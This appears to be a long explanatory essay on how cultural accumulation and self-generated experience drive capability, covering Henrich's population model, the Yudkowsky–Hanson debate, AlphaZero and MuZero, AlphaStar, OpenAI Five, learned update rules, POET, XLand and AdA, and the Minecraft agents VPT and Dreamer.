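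Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject the model because learners in small societies mostly copy their parents, and simulations in which everyone does so show no link between population and skill. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, reply that Henrich's original paper had already covered this. If learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time, the whole right-hand side of the formula is multiplied by p. This slows change but doesn't move the threshold unless p is zero. They also cite evidence that foragers first learn from their parents and later from more skilled people, so p is unlikely to be zero.

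Other objections are more serious. Vaesen and colleagues note that the model leaves out the options of people who are losing a skill, who can practise more, trade or rely on other food. Baldini (2013), in *Revisiting the effect of population size on cumulative cultural evolution*, shows that when a population consists of many small networks, its total size has little effect. The number of people each learner can observe and the accuracy of their copying usually matter more.

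Surveys of real societies give mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had richer and more complex toolkits across 40 farming and herding groups. *Expanding the causal menu* reports that environmental risk predicts hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population density does. It also quotes Collard's later count that more than two-thirds of tests failed to support the population hypothesis.

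Henrich and colleagues reply that these surveys used census figures, while the theory concerns the number of people who share information. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since nobody has good measurements of that number for past societies. Their better evidence comes from laboratory experiments, in which larger or better-connected groups built up more skill. The mechanism is therefore plausible, but its role in Tasmania and other particular cases is unproven.

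### Brains or culture

The theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated what this history implies for AI in a series of blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky attributed human success to better individual brains. The human brain is about three times the size of an ape's and has much the same design, yet only humans developed agriculture, science and spacecraft. He inferred that modest improvements to a mind's design can enormously increase what it can do. Hanson argued that humans pulled ahead because they could copy one another's innovations, so progress came from many contributors rather than from any one exceptional mind.

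Henrich is on the cultural side because his model assumes that people everywhere have the same mental abilities and attributes differences in their technology to how many people learn from one another. The AI researcher Quintin Pope took a similar position in 2023, arguing that animals do far more learning in their lifetimes than evolution does by changing genes, but that almost all of that learning used to be lost when they died. Once humans found a way to pass on what they learned, their abilities grew very quickly. Because AI developers already carry over what earlier systems learned, through saved parameters and training data, Pope concluded that human history gives no reason to expect a similar sudden leap in AI.

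This account may be too simple. Many animals passed on information without genes before humans did, through imitation, teaching by parents or changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. If passing on more information was so valuable, it is puzzling that so many species didn't do it. Something else may have made the extra information worth having, such as fire, which reduced the energy needed for digestion, or symbols, or large-scale cooperation. Studying living people can't settle which came first, because thousands of generations of natural selection within cultures have shaped their brains. Nobody knows the sequence of events well enough to base a confident forecast about AI on it.

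The archaeological record is hard to fit to either side. Handaxes changed very little for over a million years, and the pace of change rose sharply after they disappeared 300,000 to 200,000 years ago. A better brain could explain the faster change, but *The Acheulean handaxe* points out that many signs of modern behaviour appeared at African sites 90,000 to 70,000 years ago, vanished between 75,000 and 60,000 years ago, and later returned. An improvement in the brain wouldn't disappear and return. A fragile culture might explain the pattern, although the article doesn't find the cultural explanation convincing either.

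Henrich's formula suggests how both sides could be partly right. A group of 1,000 learners breaks even when a/b is 7.49. If better memory or attention reduced that ratio from 7.6 to 7.4, the group would go from slowly losing skills to slowly gaining them, and after enough generations the difference would be very large. A small change in the brain could have started the accumulation, and culture could have supplied nearly everything that followed. If so, we can infer very little about how much the brain had to improve from the size of humanity's lead over chimpanzees.

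Culture also isn't enough without a suitable brain. The apes that Herrmann and colleagues tested rarely copied a demonstrated solution, even though they had grown up in close contact with people. A machine search would therefore need both capable learners and a way to preserve what they discover.

### What it would cost to rerun history

Suppose someone already had a learner as good as a human brain and wanted it to rebuild human knowledge from nothing. About 10¹¹ people have ever been born. Cotra's figure for a brain's computation over 32 years is 10²⁴ FLOP, so rerunning all of those lives would take

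10¹¹ × 10²⁴ = 10³⁵ FLOP

This is a rough multiplication, not a published estimate. It is a millionth of Cotra's evolution anchor and about 200 million times Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used to train Grok 4.

The computation needed could be much smaller. A large share of those people died as children, and the rest spent most of their time sleeping, finding food and relearning what others already knew. If only a thousandth of human brain activity contributed to new knowledge, and a machine could skip the rest, the total would fall to 10³² FLOP. Matching the knowledge of the first farmers would also take far less computation than matching today's, since perhaps a tenth of all births came before farming.

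Other considerations raise the estimate. Artificial learners might need more computation than brains, and if they needed a thousand times more, the total would be 10³⁸ FLOP. Like the estimates for evolution, this one leaves out the computation needed to simulate a world, which would have to include realistic ores for metallurgists and realistic patients for doctors. A rerun could also lose knowledge or stall for longer than people did.

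Finally, the estimate assumes that the learner already exists. If an evolutionary search has to find it, that search takes additional compute, probably far more than recreating cultural history.

### Machines that learn from their predecessors

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) reproduced the mechanism on a very small scale in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in simple worlds where each agent could watch members of the previous generation. The chance of seeing a predecessor fell steadily to zero over an agent's lifetime, so each agent had to learn to manage alone. The agents received rewards only for doing the task, not for imitation.

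In one task, agents had to memorise a sequence of digits. In another, they had to visit coloured goals in an unknown order on a seven-by-seven grid while seeing only the nine squares in front of them. In the third, they had to find a short route through a set of cities without knowing every city's location.

In one version of the experiment, each generation started from random parameters and could learn from its predecessors only by watching them. On the digit task, agents with one generation of predecessors outperformed a lone agent that had trained for the length of five generations. On the route task, it took two generations to beat such an agent, and later generations improved little.

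Lone agents did badly partly because they settled too early on whatever they learned first. Resetting part of the network during training can correct this without any culture, and lone agents improved when Cook and colleagues tried it. Agents with both resets and predecessors did better than agents with only one of the two, so watching others had a benefit beyond that of a fresh start.

In the other version, the agents' parameters stayed fixed, and each agent learned a new problem only by remembering what it had seen. Later generations again did better than lone agents with the same total experience. However, these agents first had to learn how to learn from others, by watching a demonstrator that had access to hidden information about the answer but made some deliberate errors.

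On the digit task, agents trained with a very accurate demonstrator relied on it too heavily and accumulated less later. If the demonstrator was too unreliable, they didn't learn to use others at all.

No generation in these experiments produced anything like a new technology. People chose the tasks, wrote the rewards and selected the best agent of each generation as the model for the next. But the results show that agents can build on their predecessors' behaviour without any human examples.

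Software agents could in principle accumulate knowledge much faster than people, because they can copy it directly. Speech carries roughly 40 bits per second. A network with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, holds 1.6 × 10¹² bits, which would take more than a thousand years to say aloud. A connection carrying ten billion bits per second could transfer them in under three minutes. Not all of those bits are useful knowledge, but the new copy can do everything the original could, without the twenty years a person takes to grow up.

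Copies of an AI system can also work in parallel and pool what they learn. Developers already train large models by running copies on many chips and combining the corrections each one calculates. An expert's knowledge doesn't have to be lost when the expert dies, and a small population can keep skills that a human group of the same size would lose in Henrich's model.

In his formula, perfect copying sets a to zero, so nothing is lost. But it also sets b to zero, because identical copies don't vary, and then skill never improves. Somebody has to add the variation back, by giving the copies different experiences or making them explore. They would also need a test to distinguish improvements from mistakes, or errors would spread as easily as discoveries. Fast copying also doesn't shorten physical experiments. A thousand agents can share the result of a crop trial in seconds, but only after the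 crop has grown.

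## Learning board games by self-play: AlphaZero and its successors

The rules of a board game determine who won, which provides a way to tell improvements from mistakes. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use these results to improve over many generations without human examples. Each version of the program plays against itself, and the next version trains on the records of those games.

### The training loop

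AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability, p, for each possible move and a value, v, that predicts the result of the game on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Training starts from random parameters, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move, the program explores possible continuations with Monte Carlo tree search, rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. During training, it runs 800 simulations per move. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to a running average for every move along the line.

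At each step of a simulation, the search follows the move with the highest score. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, which introduced AlphaZero's successor MuZero, define the score of a move a as

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value the search has found for the move so far, and P(a) is the network's probability for it. N(a) counts the simulations that have tried the move, and N counts those that have tried any move from the same position. The factor c starts at 1.25 and rises only to 1.29 after 800 simulations. The Q term favours moves that have turned out well, while the other term favours moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

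The program then converts the visit counts into a new set of probabilities, π, and draws its move from them. When the game ends, the rules supply the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over all moves and k is a small constant. The first part is large when the network forecast the wrong result. The second shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search, and the third discourages large parameters. The updated network plays the next games.

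### A small search by hand

Suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B, and the network gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. In the search, values run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and an untried move starts with an average of 0. For simplicity, suppose every position the search reaches through A has a value of 0.4 and every position it reaches through B a value of 0.7. With c at 1.25, eight simulations go as follows.

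| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A (the network's favourite breaks the tie) |
| 2 | 0.775 | 0.500 | A |
| 3 | 0.754 | 0.707 | A |
| 4 | 0.725 | 0.866 | B |
| 5 | 0.775 | 1.200 | B |
| 6 | 0.819 | 1.073 | B |
| 7 | 0.859 | 1.006 | B |
| 8 | 0.896 | 0.965 | B |

In the fourth row, for example, the search has tried A three times and has not yet tried B. A scores 0.4 + 1.25 × 0.6 × √3/4, or 0.725, and B scores 0 + 1.25 × 0.4 × √3/1, or 0.866. The search therefore tries B, which turns out to be better than A, and keeps returning to it.

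The final visit counts are three for A and five for B, so π is 0.375 for A and 0.625 for B. The network had given A the higher probability, but after the search B has the higher one. With 800 simulations and the same values, B would receive more than 90 per cent of the visits.

The network is trained to match these probabilities. With its original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the second part of the loss is 0.764, and it would fall to 0.662 if the network matched the search exactly. If the network had predicted a result of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first part would add (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, to the loss.

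### Why the search can teach the network

The network evaluates a position without looking ahead, while the search combines the network's evaluations of hundreds of positions that could follow. Many of these evaluations are wrong, but averaging cancels some of the errors. Silver and colleagues contrast this with traditional chess programs, which look for the best reply at every turn and can therefore carry one large error back to the current move.

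Averaging an untrained network's evaluations can't make them reliable, so the first reliable information has to come from the rules. Near the end of a game, some simulations reach finished positions, which the rules score correctly however bad the network is. The network learns to recognise positions that are nearly won or lost. Searches that start a few moves earlier then reach positions the network can already evaluate, and accurate evaluation spreads backwards towards the opening.

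A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, so each game gives the network about 150 sets of improved move probabilities to imitate, as well as one result.

Experiments with MuZero on the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man* support this explanation. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that agents learned faster when they used more simulations per move in training. When they replaced MuZero's training target with a standard one that used no search, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. By the end of training, the network played well across the Atari games even with a single simulation per move, so it had learned much of what the search had found.

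A new network may not be stronger than the one before it. AlphaGo Zero's designers guarded against setbacks by replacing the current best network only when a new one won at least 55 per cent of games against it. AlphaZero skipped this test and still improved, which suggests that setbacks were not a serious problem in these games.

### What the programs achieved

After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero played like a human beginner, greedily trying to capture stones. After 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and which groups of stones can survive, and after 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained for several months. AlphaGo Zero beat that version 100–0, running on four TPUs, Google's specialised chips for neural networks, while its opponent used 48.

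After 40 days and about 29 million games, AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11. Its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, reached 5,185, against 3,739 for the version that beat Lee Sedol. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about three-quarters of games, so AlphaGo Zero's 1,446-point lead over that version implies losing only about one game in 4,000.

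The DeepMind team also trained a network to predict the moves of human experts. It was the stronger player at first, but according to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, the self-play network overtook it within a few more hours and ended at a much higher level. This is good evidence that imitation alone can't reach as high a level as self-play. It doesn't show that starting from human games is harmful, because the imitating network never practised against itself. AlphaGo Master learned from both human games and self-play, but it also used hand-designed descriptions of the board, so its defeat doesn't settle the question either.

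AlphaZero applied almost the same method to three games. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports the following results.

| Game | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, the 2017 computer champion | Won 91.2% of games |
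| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, after equally many training steps | Won 61% of games |

AlphaZero's training was short but involved an enormous amount of practice. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games, and in chess AlphaZero played 44 million in nine hours, or nearly 1,400 per second. A person who played ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play as many.

Once trained, AlphaZero searched far more selectively than its opponents. It examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, yet it won their match even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. During training, it also rediscovered the most popular human chess openings without seeing a human game.

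### What people still supplied

AlphaZero's programmers gave it the rules, which provided a perfect simulator and a definite result for every game. They also built in the tree search and the convolutional network. For the earlier AlphaGo Zero, they had used the board's symmetries to turn each position into eight. Smaller contributions included a cap on game length and an adjustment that made the search explore more evenly in games with few legal moves.

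Marcus attributes much of the success to this machinery and adds that the people who chose it knew Go very well. One of AlphaGo Zero's 17 authors was a European Go champion, and ten had worked on the original AlphaGo. The trained program was also less flexible than a human player, who could switch to a larger board or try to lose on purpose without learning the game again. Marcus accepts that the method may suit other two-player games in which everything is visible and nothing depends on chance. He sees no reason to expect it to work elsewhere, and predicted that a single system for both board games and Atari games would probably need more built-in machinery than the separate systems had used.

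The best reply is that the programmers supplied the form of the games but almost nothing about how to play them well. Stockfish had hand-designed measures of king safety and pawn structure, and many rules for choosing which moves to examine. AlphaZero had none of these and had to learn for itself which positions were good. DeepMind then answered Marcus's prediction by building a system that played both kinds of game with less built-in knowledge than AlphaZero.

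### What MuZero removed

AlphaZero's search uses the rules of the game to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise when the game is over. MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses a learned model for all three.

The model has three parts. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, then predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third predicts move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. The search moves from one hidden state to the next without running the game itself.

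To train the model, the program takes a position from a recorded game and gives the model that position and the next five actions. It compares the model's predictions at each step with the rewards, the search results and the eventual outcome, then adjusts all three parts of the model together. The hidden state only has to contain the information needed for these predictions, so it doesn't have to resemble a board.

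MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go and matched it in chess and shogi. On 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the previous best learning system on 42 of them. Marcus was therefore wrong that playing both kinds of game would take more built-in machinery.

However, MuZero did without the rules only in planning. During training, a conventional program still ran each of the millions of games MuZero needed, enforced the rules and reported the score. MuZero also received a list of legal moves for the current position, though not for the positions it predicted while planning. In chess, the designers used their knowledge of the rules to choose the network's input, giving it the last 100 board positions so that it could predict draws correctly.

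MuZero also kept convolution and tree search, so it doesn't show that the method could work without them. The *Ms. Pac-Man* comparison, in which removing search from training lowered the final score, supports Marcus's view that built-in search matters. The benefit of more search varied by game. In Go, MuZero kept improving as its search time rose to 100 times that used in training, but in the Atari games it stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because its model of those games was less accurate.

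The amount of practice MuZero needs would also be a problem outside games. A version designed to use less experience still took 200 million frames per Atari game, about 39 days of continuous play. A simulator can provide that quickly, but a robot in a workshop would have to practice for the full 39 days, and someone would have to repair anything it broke.

### Why Go suits the method

A computer can update a Go or chess board almost instantly, return to any earlier position and try another move. AlphaZero's training depended heavily on this. Its 44 million training games of chess involved nearly three trillion simulations, at about 80 moves per game and 800 simulations per move. Proof-checking software offers some of the same advantages, which helped DeepMind extend the approach to mathematics with AlphaProof.

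Go also provides feedback at every level of skill, because even random play produces a winner and the opponent improves along with the program. The program therefore wins about half its games throughout training, which makes the results as informative as possible, whereas a fixed opponent would be too strong at first and too weak later.

In the games AlphaZero plays, both players can see the whole board, so its search can start from the exact position. In a game with hidden information, a player must also consider what the opponent might be holding or doing out of sight, and AlphaZero's search can't represent that. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that MuZero doesn't directly address games such as poker either.

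Finally, a version that beats its predecessor at Go is usually stronger against other opponents too. This isn't true of every game. In rock-paper-scissors, training against a program that always played rock would produce one that always played paper, then one that always played scissors, then one that always played rock again. Each would beat the one before it. Games with partners or several players create further difficulties, since success depends on what the others expect.

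### StarCraft and Dota 2

StarCraft II, a real-time war game in which players build armies, lacks several of these features. Players can't see most of what their opponents are doing, and strategies can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) reports that ordinary self-play was not enough to produce strong players.

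DeepMind therefore began AlphaStar's training with recordings of human games. As *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes, the network first learned to imitate players in general and then a smaller group of very strong players, which raised its win rate against the game's "elite" computer opponent by nine percentage points. DeepMind also gave it summaries of the strategies people had used, which helped especially early in a match, when there is little fighting and so little feedback.

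AlphaStar then practised in a league of agents. The main agents trained to beat every other agent, while exploiters trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents. The main agents played more often against the opponents they found hardest to beat, so forgetting how to beat an old strategy made them lose more games. The league ran for 14 days with 16 TPUs per agent, and each agent experienced up to 200 years of play.

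AlphaStar finished above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players. But *AI and Wargaming* (2020) points out that it reached Grandmaster, the top rank, only when training began with human demonstrations. In DeepMind's tests, versions that learned without human data did far worse. Self-play alone might have mastered StarCraft with a longer run or better exploration, but a method close to the best available in 2019, with an ample budget, still needed human data.

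OpenAI built OpenAI Five to play Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. The system learned by self-play, without imitating human games. It played 80 per cent of its games against its latest version and 20 per cent against older ones (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). It used no tree search, so it had no moves improved by search to imitate.

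Without that help, winning alone provided very little feedback. OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, compared with 150 moves in a game of Go. The team used its knowledge of Dota 2 to write a table of additional rewards. The program gained points for collecting gold, staying healthy and destroying towers, and lost them when a hero died or stood in the wrong part of the map. Winning was worth 5 points and destroying an enemy barracks 6, but every reward except the one for winning fell by 40 per cent for every ten minutes of play.

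People supplied other knowledge. They wrote scripts that determined which equipment to buy and which abilities to develop. During training, the program varied the equipment using statistics from human games, the only human game data in the system. OpenAI Five received the state of the game as about 16,000 numbers instead of as screen images, and it could play only 17 of the 117 heroes.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. It then won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 public games, although its opponents abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. Training took ten months and about 6.7 × 10²² FLOP.

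The hand-written rewards may not have been necessary. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded the program only for winning. To their surprise, it learned to beat a simple scripted opponent consistently, though it needed far more practice than the version trained with all the hand-written rewards. Its skill rating reached 155, compared with 0 for random play, about 100 for the scripted opponent and 254 for the version that beat Team OG. The team didn't test whether rewarding only wins could have taken the program to championship level.

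AlphaStar's recordings of human games and OpenAI Five's reward table both helped with the long delay between an action and the result of the game. AlphaStar's network learned sensible actions from the recordings before it could discover them for itself, while OpenAI Five's network received partial credit before the game ended.

### A learning rule that people did not write

In all these systems, people wrote the rule for updating the network from experience. For AlphaZero, this rule was a loss function that trained the network to predict the winner and copy the search. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated the design of this rule.

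They trained a large group of agents in many games, using a second network as the learning rule for all of them. This "meta-network" receives an agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and produces targets for how the agent should act and what it should predict. The agent adjusts its parameters to bring its behavior and predictions closer to these targets. The training program calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have affected the agents' later rewards, and adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have raised those rewards.

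The meta-network began with random parameters, so its first rule was useless. The agents also made predictions whose meaning the researchers had not specified. During training, some of these came to signal upcoming large rewards and how varied the agent's future choices would be. The researchers then stopped changing the rule and used it to train new agents.

The team developed a version called Disco57 on 57 Atari games, and it also worked in other sets of games with very different screens and actions. They then added those games, for a total of 103, to create Disco103, and tested both rules on a further group. The discovered rules matched or beat leading human-designed ones on several demanding benchmarks. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) had described an earlier version with more modest results. Its rule, discovered using only toy problems,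 performed reasonably well on Atari.

The search that produced Disco57 is relevant to Byrnes's argument that people will keep writing learning algorithms because each test takes a lifetime of learning. Gaspard (2026) reports in *GREMLIN* that Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps in each of the 57 games. An agent's longest lifetime was 200 million steps, so the search used the equivalent of only 171 full lifetimes. The search could be this short because the training program calculated which way to change the rule, whereas evolution would have tried changes at random. It still took a lot of computing power, with Disco103 occupying 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours.

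The work reduces how much human knowledge enters through the architecture and learning algorithm, because people no longer have to write the update rule. They still designed the meta-network and the method that trained it. They also chose the games, and the rule improved as the games became more numerous and varied, so some of the knowledge that people once put into the algorithm now enters through the choice of tasks.

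Gaspard tried to reduce that contribution too, by replacing the human-designed games with random ones. In each game, one untrained network determines how a list of 32 numbers changes after each action, and other untrained networks determine the reward. With 16 of these games and a much smaller training budget, the trained rule outperformed an untrained one in all 26 games tested, including six that people had designed.

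The discovered rule still performed worse than DQN, DeepMind's older Atari method, which uses a human-designed rule. On a simulated Moon landing, agents scored −185 on average with the untrained rule, 47 with the discovered rule and 188 with DQN. DQN also scored higher on all six human-designed games. Results with the discovered rule varied widely between runs. In *Space Invaders*, three of the five agents using it came close to DQN's average, while the other two did worse than agents with the untrained rule.

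The random games also depended on human choices. Gaspard designed the form of their rewards and kept only games in which a version of DQN could learn to beat simple repeated actions. Because he ran the discovery process only once, he couldn't tell whether the remaining gap came from too little training or from games that were too similar.

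## Inventing the tasks as well as solving them

A board game comes with its task already defined. Once a program has mastered Go, further practice improves only its Go. General capability requires a huge variety of tasks, in an order the learner can handle, and people could hardly write them all.

In *AI-GAs* (2019), the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposes "AI-generating algorithms", which would learn three things that people usually design: the network's architecture, its learning rule and the environments it trains in. Google Brain's search for an image network is an example of learning an architecture, and Disco57 is a learned rule. Clune considers learning the environments the hardest and least studied of the three.

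In self-play, the opponent keeps improving but the rest of the world stays the same. Clune points out that no amount of virtual football will teach an agent to drive or write poetry. He also argues from the history of computer vision. Programmers wrote detectors for edges and textures by hand until about 2012, when networks that learned everything from data outperformed those detectors.

Clune thought this approach was more likely than ordinary engineering to produce general AI first, although he was very uncertain. So far the broadest abilities have come from language models trained on human text, which is evidence against his forecast but doesn't rule out the method. He accepted that it might need far more computation than anyone had in 2019. It also wouldn't start from nothing, because researchers would still choose the basic components, such as the types of artificial neuron.

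Clune prefers to generate many kinds of task without aiming at a particular one, and expects general intelligence to emerge as the solution to some of them. Rewarding environments for making agents more intelligent has two problems. First, an intelligence test gives no guidance until the agents are already quite clever. Bacteria would all fail an IQ test, for example, so nobody could use the scores to breed cleverer ones. Second, a distant goal can mislead. Microwave ovens came from research on radar, which an engineer looking for slightly faster ways to heat food would have ignored.

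### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

A system that invents its own tasks needs a generator that creates environments, often by making small random changes to existing ones. A filter then discards those that are too easy or too hard, and agents train on the rest. Some systems also test each agent in the other agents' environments and copy it into any environment where it does better than the current agent.

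The filter matters because an agent learns almost nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. One way to score a task is by learning progress, the improvement in the agent's score after some practice. Another is regret, the gap between the agent's current score and the best possible score. The invented figures below show how the two differ.

| Task | Score before practice | Score after practice | Best possible score | Learning progress | Regret before practice |
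|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly mastered | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Within reach | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Solvable, but far too hard for now | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Guessing coin tosses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rule out the coin tosses, which a filter for a 50 per cent success rate would keep. But regret is highest for the task that is still far too hard, while learning progress is highest for the one within reach. Regret also has to be estimated, because nobody knows the best possible score for a newly invented task. To measure learning progress, the system must first spend compute practising the task.

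Clune suggests a second condition, that agents trained in other environments should learn the new one faster than beginners do. If a beginner needs ten million steps and an experienced agent needs two million, the new environment has something in common with the old ones. If both need ten million, the new environment may be hard in some arbitrary way, so that learning it helps with nothing else. He offers this as an idea to test rather than a solution.

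### Obstacle courses that direct training could not solve

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) tested the full loop on a simulated two-legged robot. Each environment was an obstacle course defined by a few numbers, such as stump height, gap width and ground roughness. The robot gained points for moving forward and lost 100 if it fell. It solved a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points.

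POET began with flat ground and a robot controlled by a random network. Once a robot scored 200 on its course, POET could make altered copies of the course. It kept a copy only if the robot scored between 50 and 300 on it, and it favored courses unlike earlier ones. Twenty courses were active at a time, and POET regularly tried each robot on the others' courses.

The team then took courses that POET had invented and solved, and trained new robots directly on each one with the same learning algorithm. The best of five attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on very rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps. These robots had learned to walk up to a difficult obstacle and stand still, which avoided the penalty for falling.

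A gradual curriculum did better. It started from flat ground and added difficulty step by step towards the chosen course, with as much training as POET had used to get there. Agents trained this way often solved the easiest of three grades of course, but fell well short on the other two.

One robot's history suggests why POET got further. On flat ground, the robot had learned to shuffle without standing up. POET moved a copy to a course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. POET then copied the standing robot back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. The original shuffling robot reached only 309 with the same amount of training. A person designing a curriculum for walking on flat ground would be unlikely to include stumps.

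The comparison with direct training favours POET, because the team picked the test courses from those POET had already solved. The other methods had to solve those particular courses, while POET could succeed at any it found. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a course chosen in advance. Their experiment without copying between courses is a fairer test, and in it POET solved none of the courses in the hardest grade. Each full run took ten days on 256 processor cores to train networks of only about 2,800 parameters.

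### XLand and AdA

DeepMind used automatic task selection on a much larger scale in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a generator that lays out terrain and objects, then builds goals from simple relations such as holding a purple sphere or being near a yellow one. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is to stay out of sight.

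The filter compared ten attempts by the agent with ten by a player that acted at random, each scored on a scale from 0 to 900. With the example settings that Stooke and colleagues give, a task qualifies if the random player averages less than 5, the agent beats it by at least 2 points every time, and the agent never scores above 450. If the random player scored between 0 and 4 and the agent between 20 and 300, the agent would train on that task, but a single agent score of 460 would remove it as too easy. The system also adjusted these settings during training by copying and altering the settings of agents that performed better on a separate set of tasks.

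Agents early in training still had trouble finding any reward. So for the first two of five generations, the team rewarded agents for achieving a goal, then for undoing it, then for achieving it again. This taught them to keep changing things in their surroundings. Each later generation began by imitating the best agent of the one before, so none of the agents' teachers were human.

DeepMind (2021) reports that each agent in the last generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, equal to more than 800 years of play at the game's normal speed. The final agent earned some reward on every test task that a person could have solved, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that it had never played. This is a low standard, since a moment's success is enough to earn some reward. On a set of hand-made tasks, the agent averaged 585 out of 900. In a separate experiment,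 removing the automatic choice of tasks cut the score on the agents' weaker tasks by about 65 per cent.

DeepMind's next agent, AdA, had to work out new rules as it played. In one example from *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), a yellow sphere and a black cube vanish when they come close together, and a purple cube appears. The game could hide such rules, so that AdA had to discover them by experiment. AdA got several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. It remembered earlier attempts, but its parameters stayed fixed.

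The new version of XLand allowed more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. The team drew 25 billion of them by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games, and trained AdA for 100 billion steps. Choosing tasks by estimated regret worked much better than choosing them at random. AdA improved with repeated attempts on more than 80 per cent of 1,000 new machine-made tasks.

On 30 hand-made tasks, AdA also improved about as quickly from one attempt to the next as human players did. The players reported a delay in the controls, which may have lowered their scores. They solved a few tasks that AdA couldn't, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. AdA had learned to adapt quickly to the kinds of problem XLand contained, but not to every kind of problem.

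### Minecraft with and without human video

Researchers can use the video game Minecraft to compare learning from people with learning alone. Players gather materials and make tools in a world that is randomly generated for each game. To get a diamond, a player must first collect or make a series of other items, such as wood, a stone pickaxe and iron. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get a diamond.

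OpenAI's VPT began with human play. For *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) collected 270,000 hours of online video and kept the 70,000 that were suitable. Since videos don't record which keys the player pressed, the team paid people to play while a program recorded their actions. The team trained a network on 1,962 hours of these recordings to work out the actions from the video, then used it to label the online videos. A second network learned to imitate the players from the labelled videos.

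After extra training to imitate play from the early part of the game, this network trained by reinforcement learning for 1.4 × 10¹⁰ frames, or about 22 years of play. It then found diamonds in almost 20 per cent of ten-minute games, compared with 15 per cent for skilled human players. It made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of games, while the humans did so in 12 per cent.

Baker's team also ran the reinforcement learning from random parameters, and the agent earned almost no reward. It never learned to collect logs reliably, which is normally the first step. VPT used an ordinary mouse and keyboard, and getting one log meant choosing to attack 60 times in a row. If a random player attacks half the time, the chance of 60 attacks in a row is about one in 10¹⁸.

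Dreamer, from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, found diamonds without any human examples. Like MuZero, it learns a model of its environment, called a world model, but it practises on short sequences that the model generates instead of using the model to search for moves. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports that every agent trained on Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play. Each agent used one graphics chip for nine days. VPT's imitation stage alone had used 720 chips of an older type for nine days.

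However, people made the game easier for Dreamer. It used the controls from a Minecraft competition, in which the player can craft an item with a single command instead of dragging objects around a menu. The team also changed how blocks break so that Dreamer didn't have to hold a key down for a long time, which had stopped OpenAI's agent when it started from random parameters. Both teams also gave partial credit for items on the way to the diamond.

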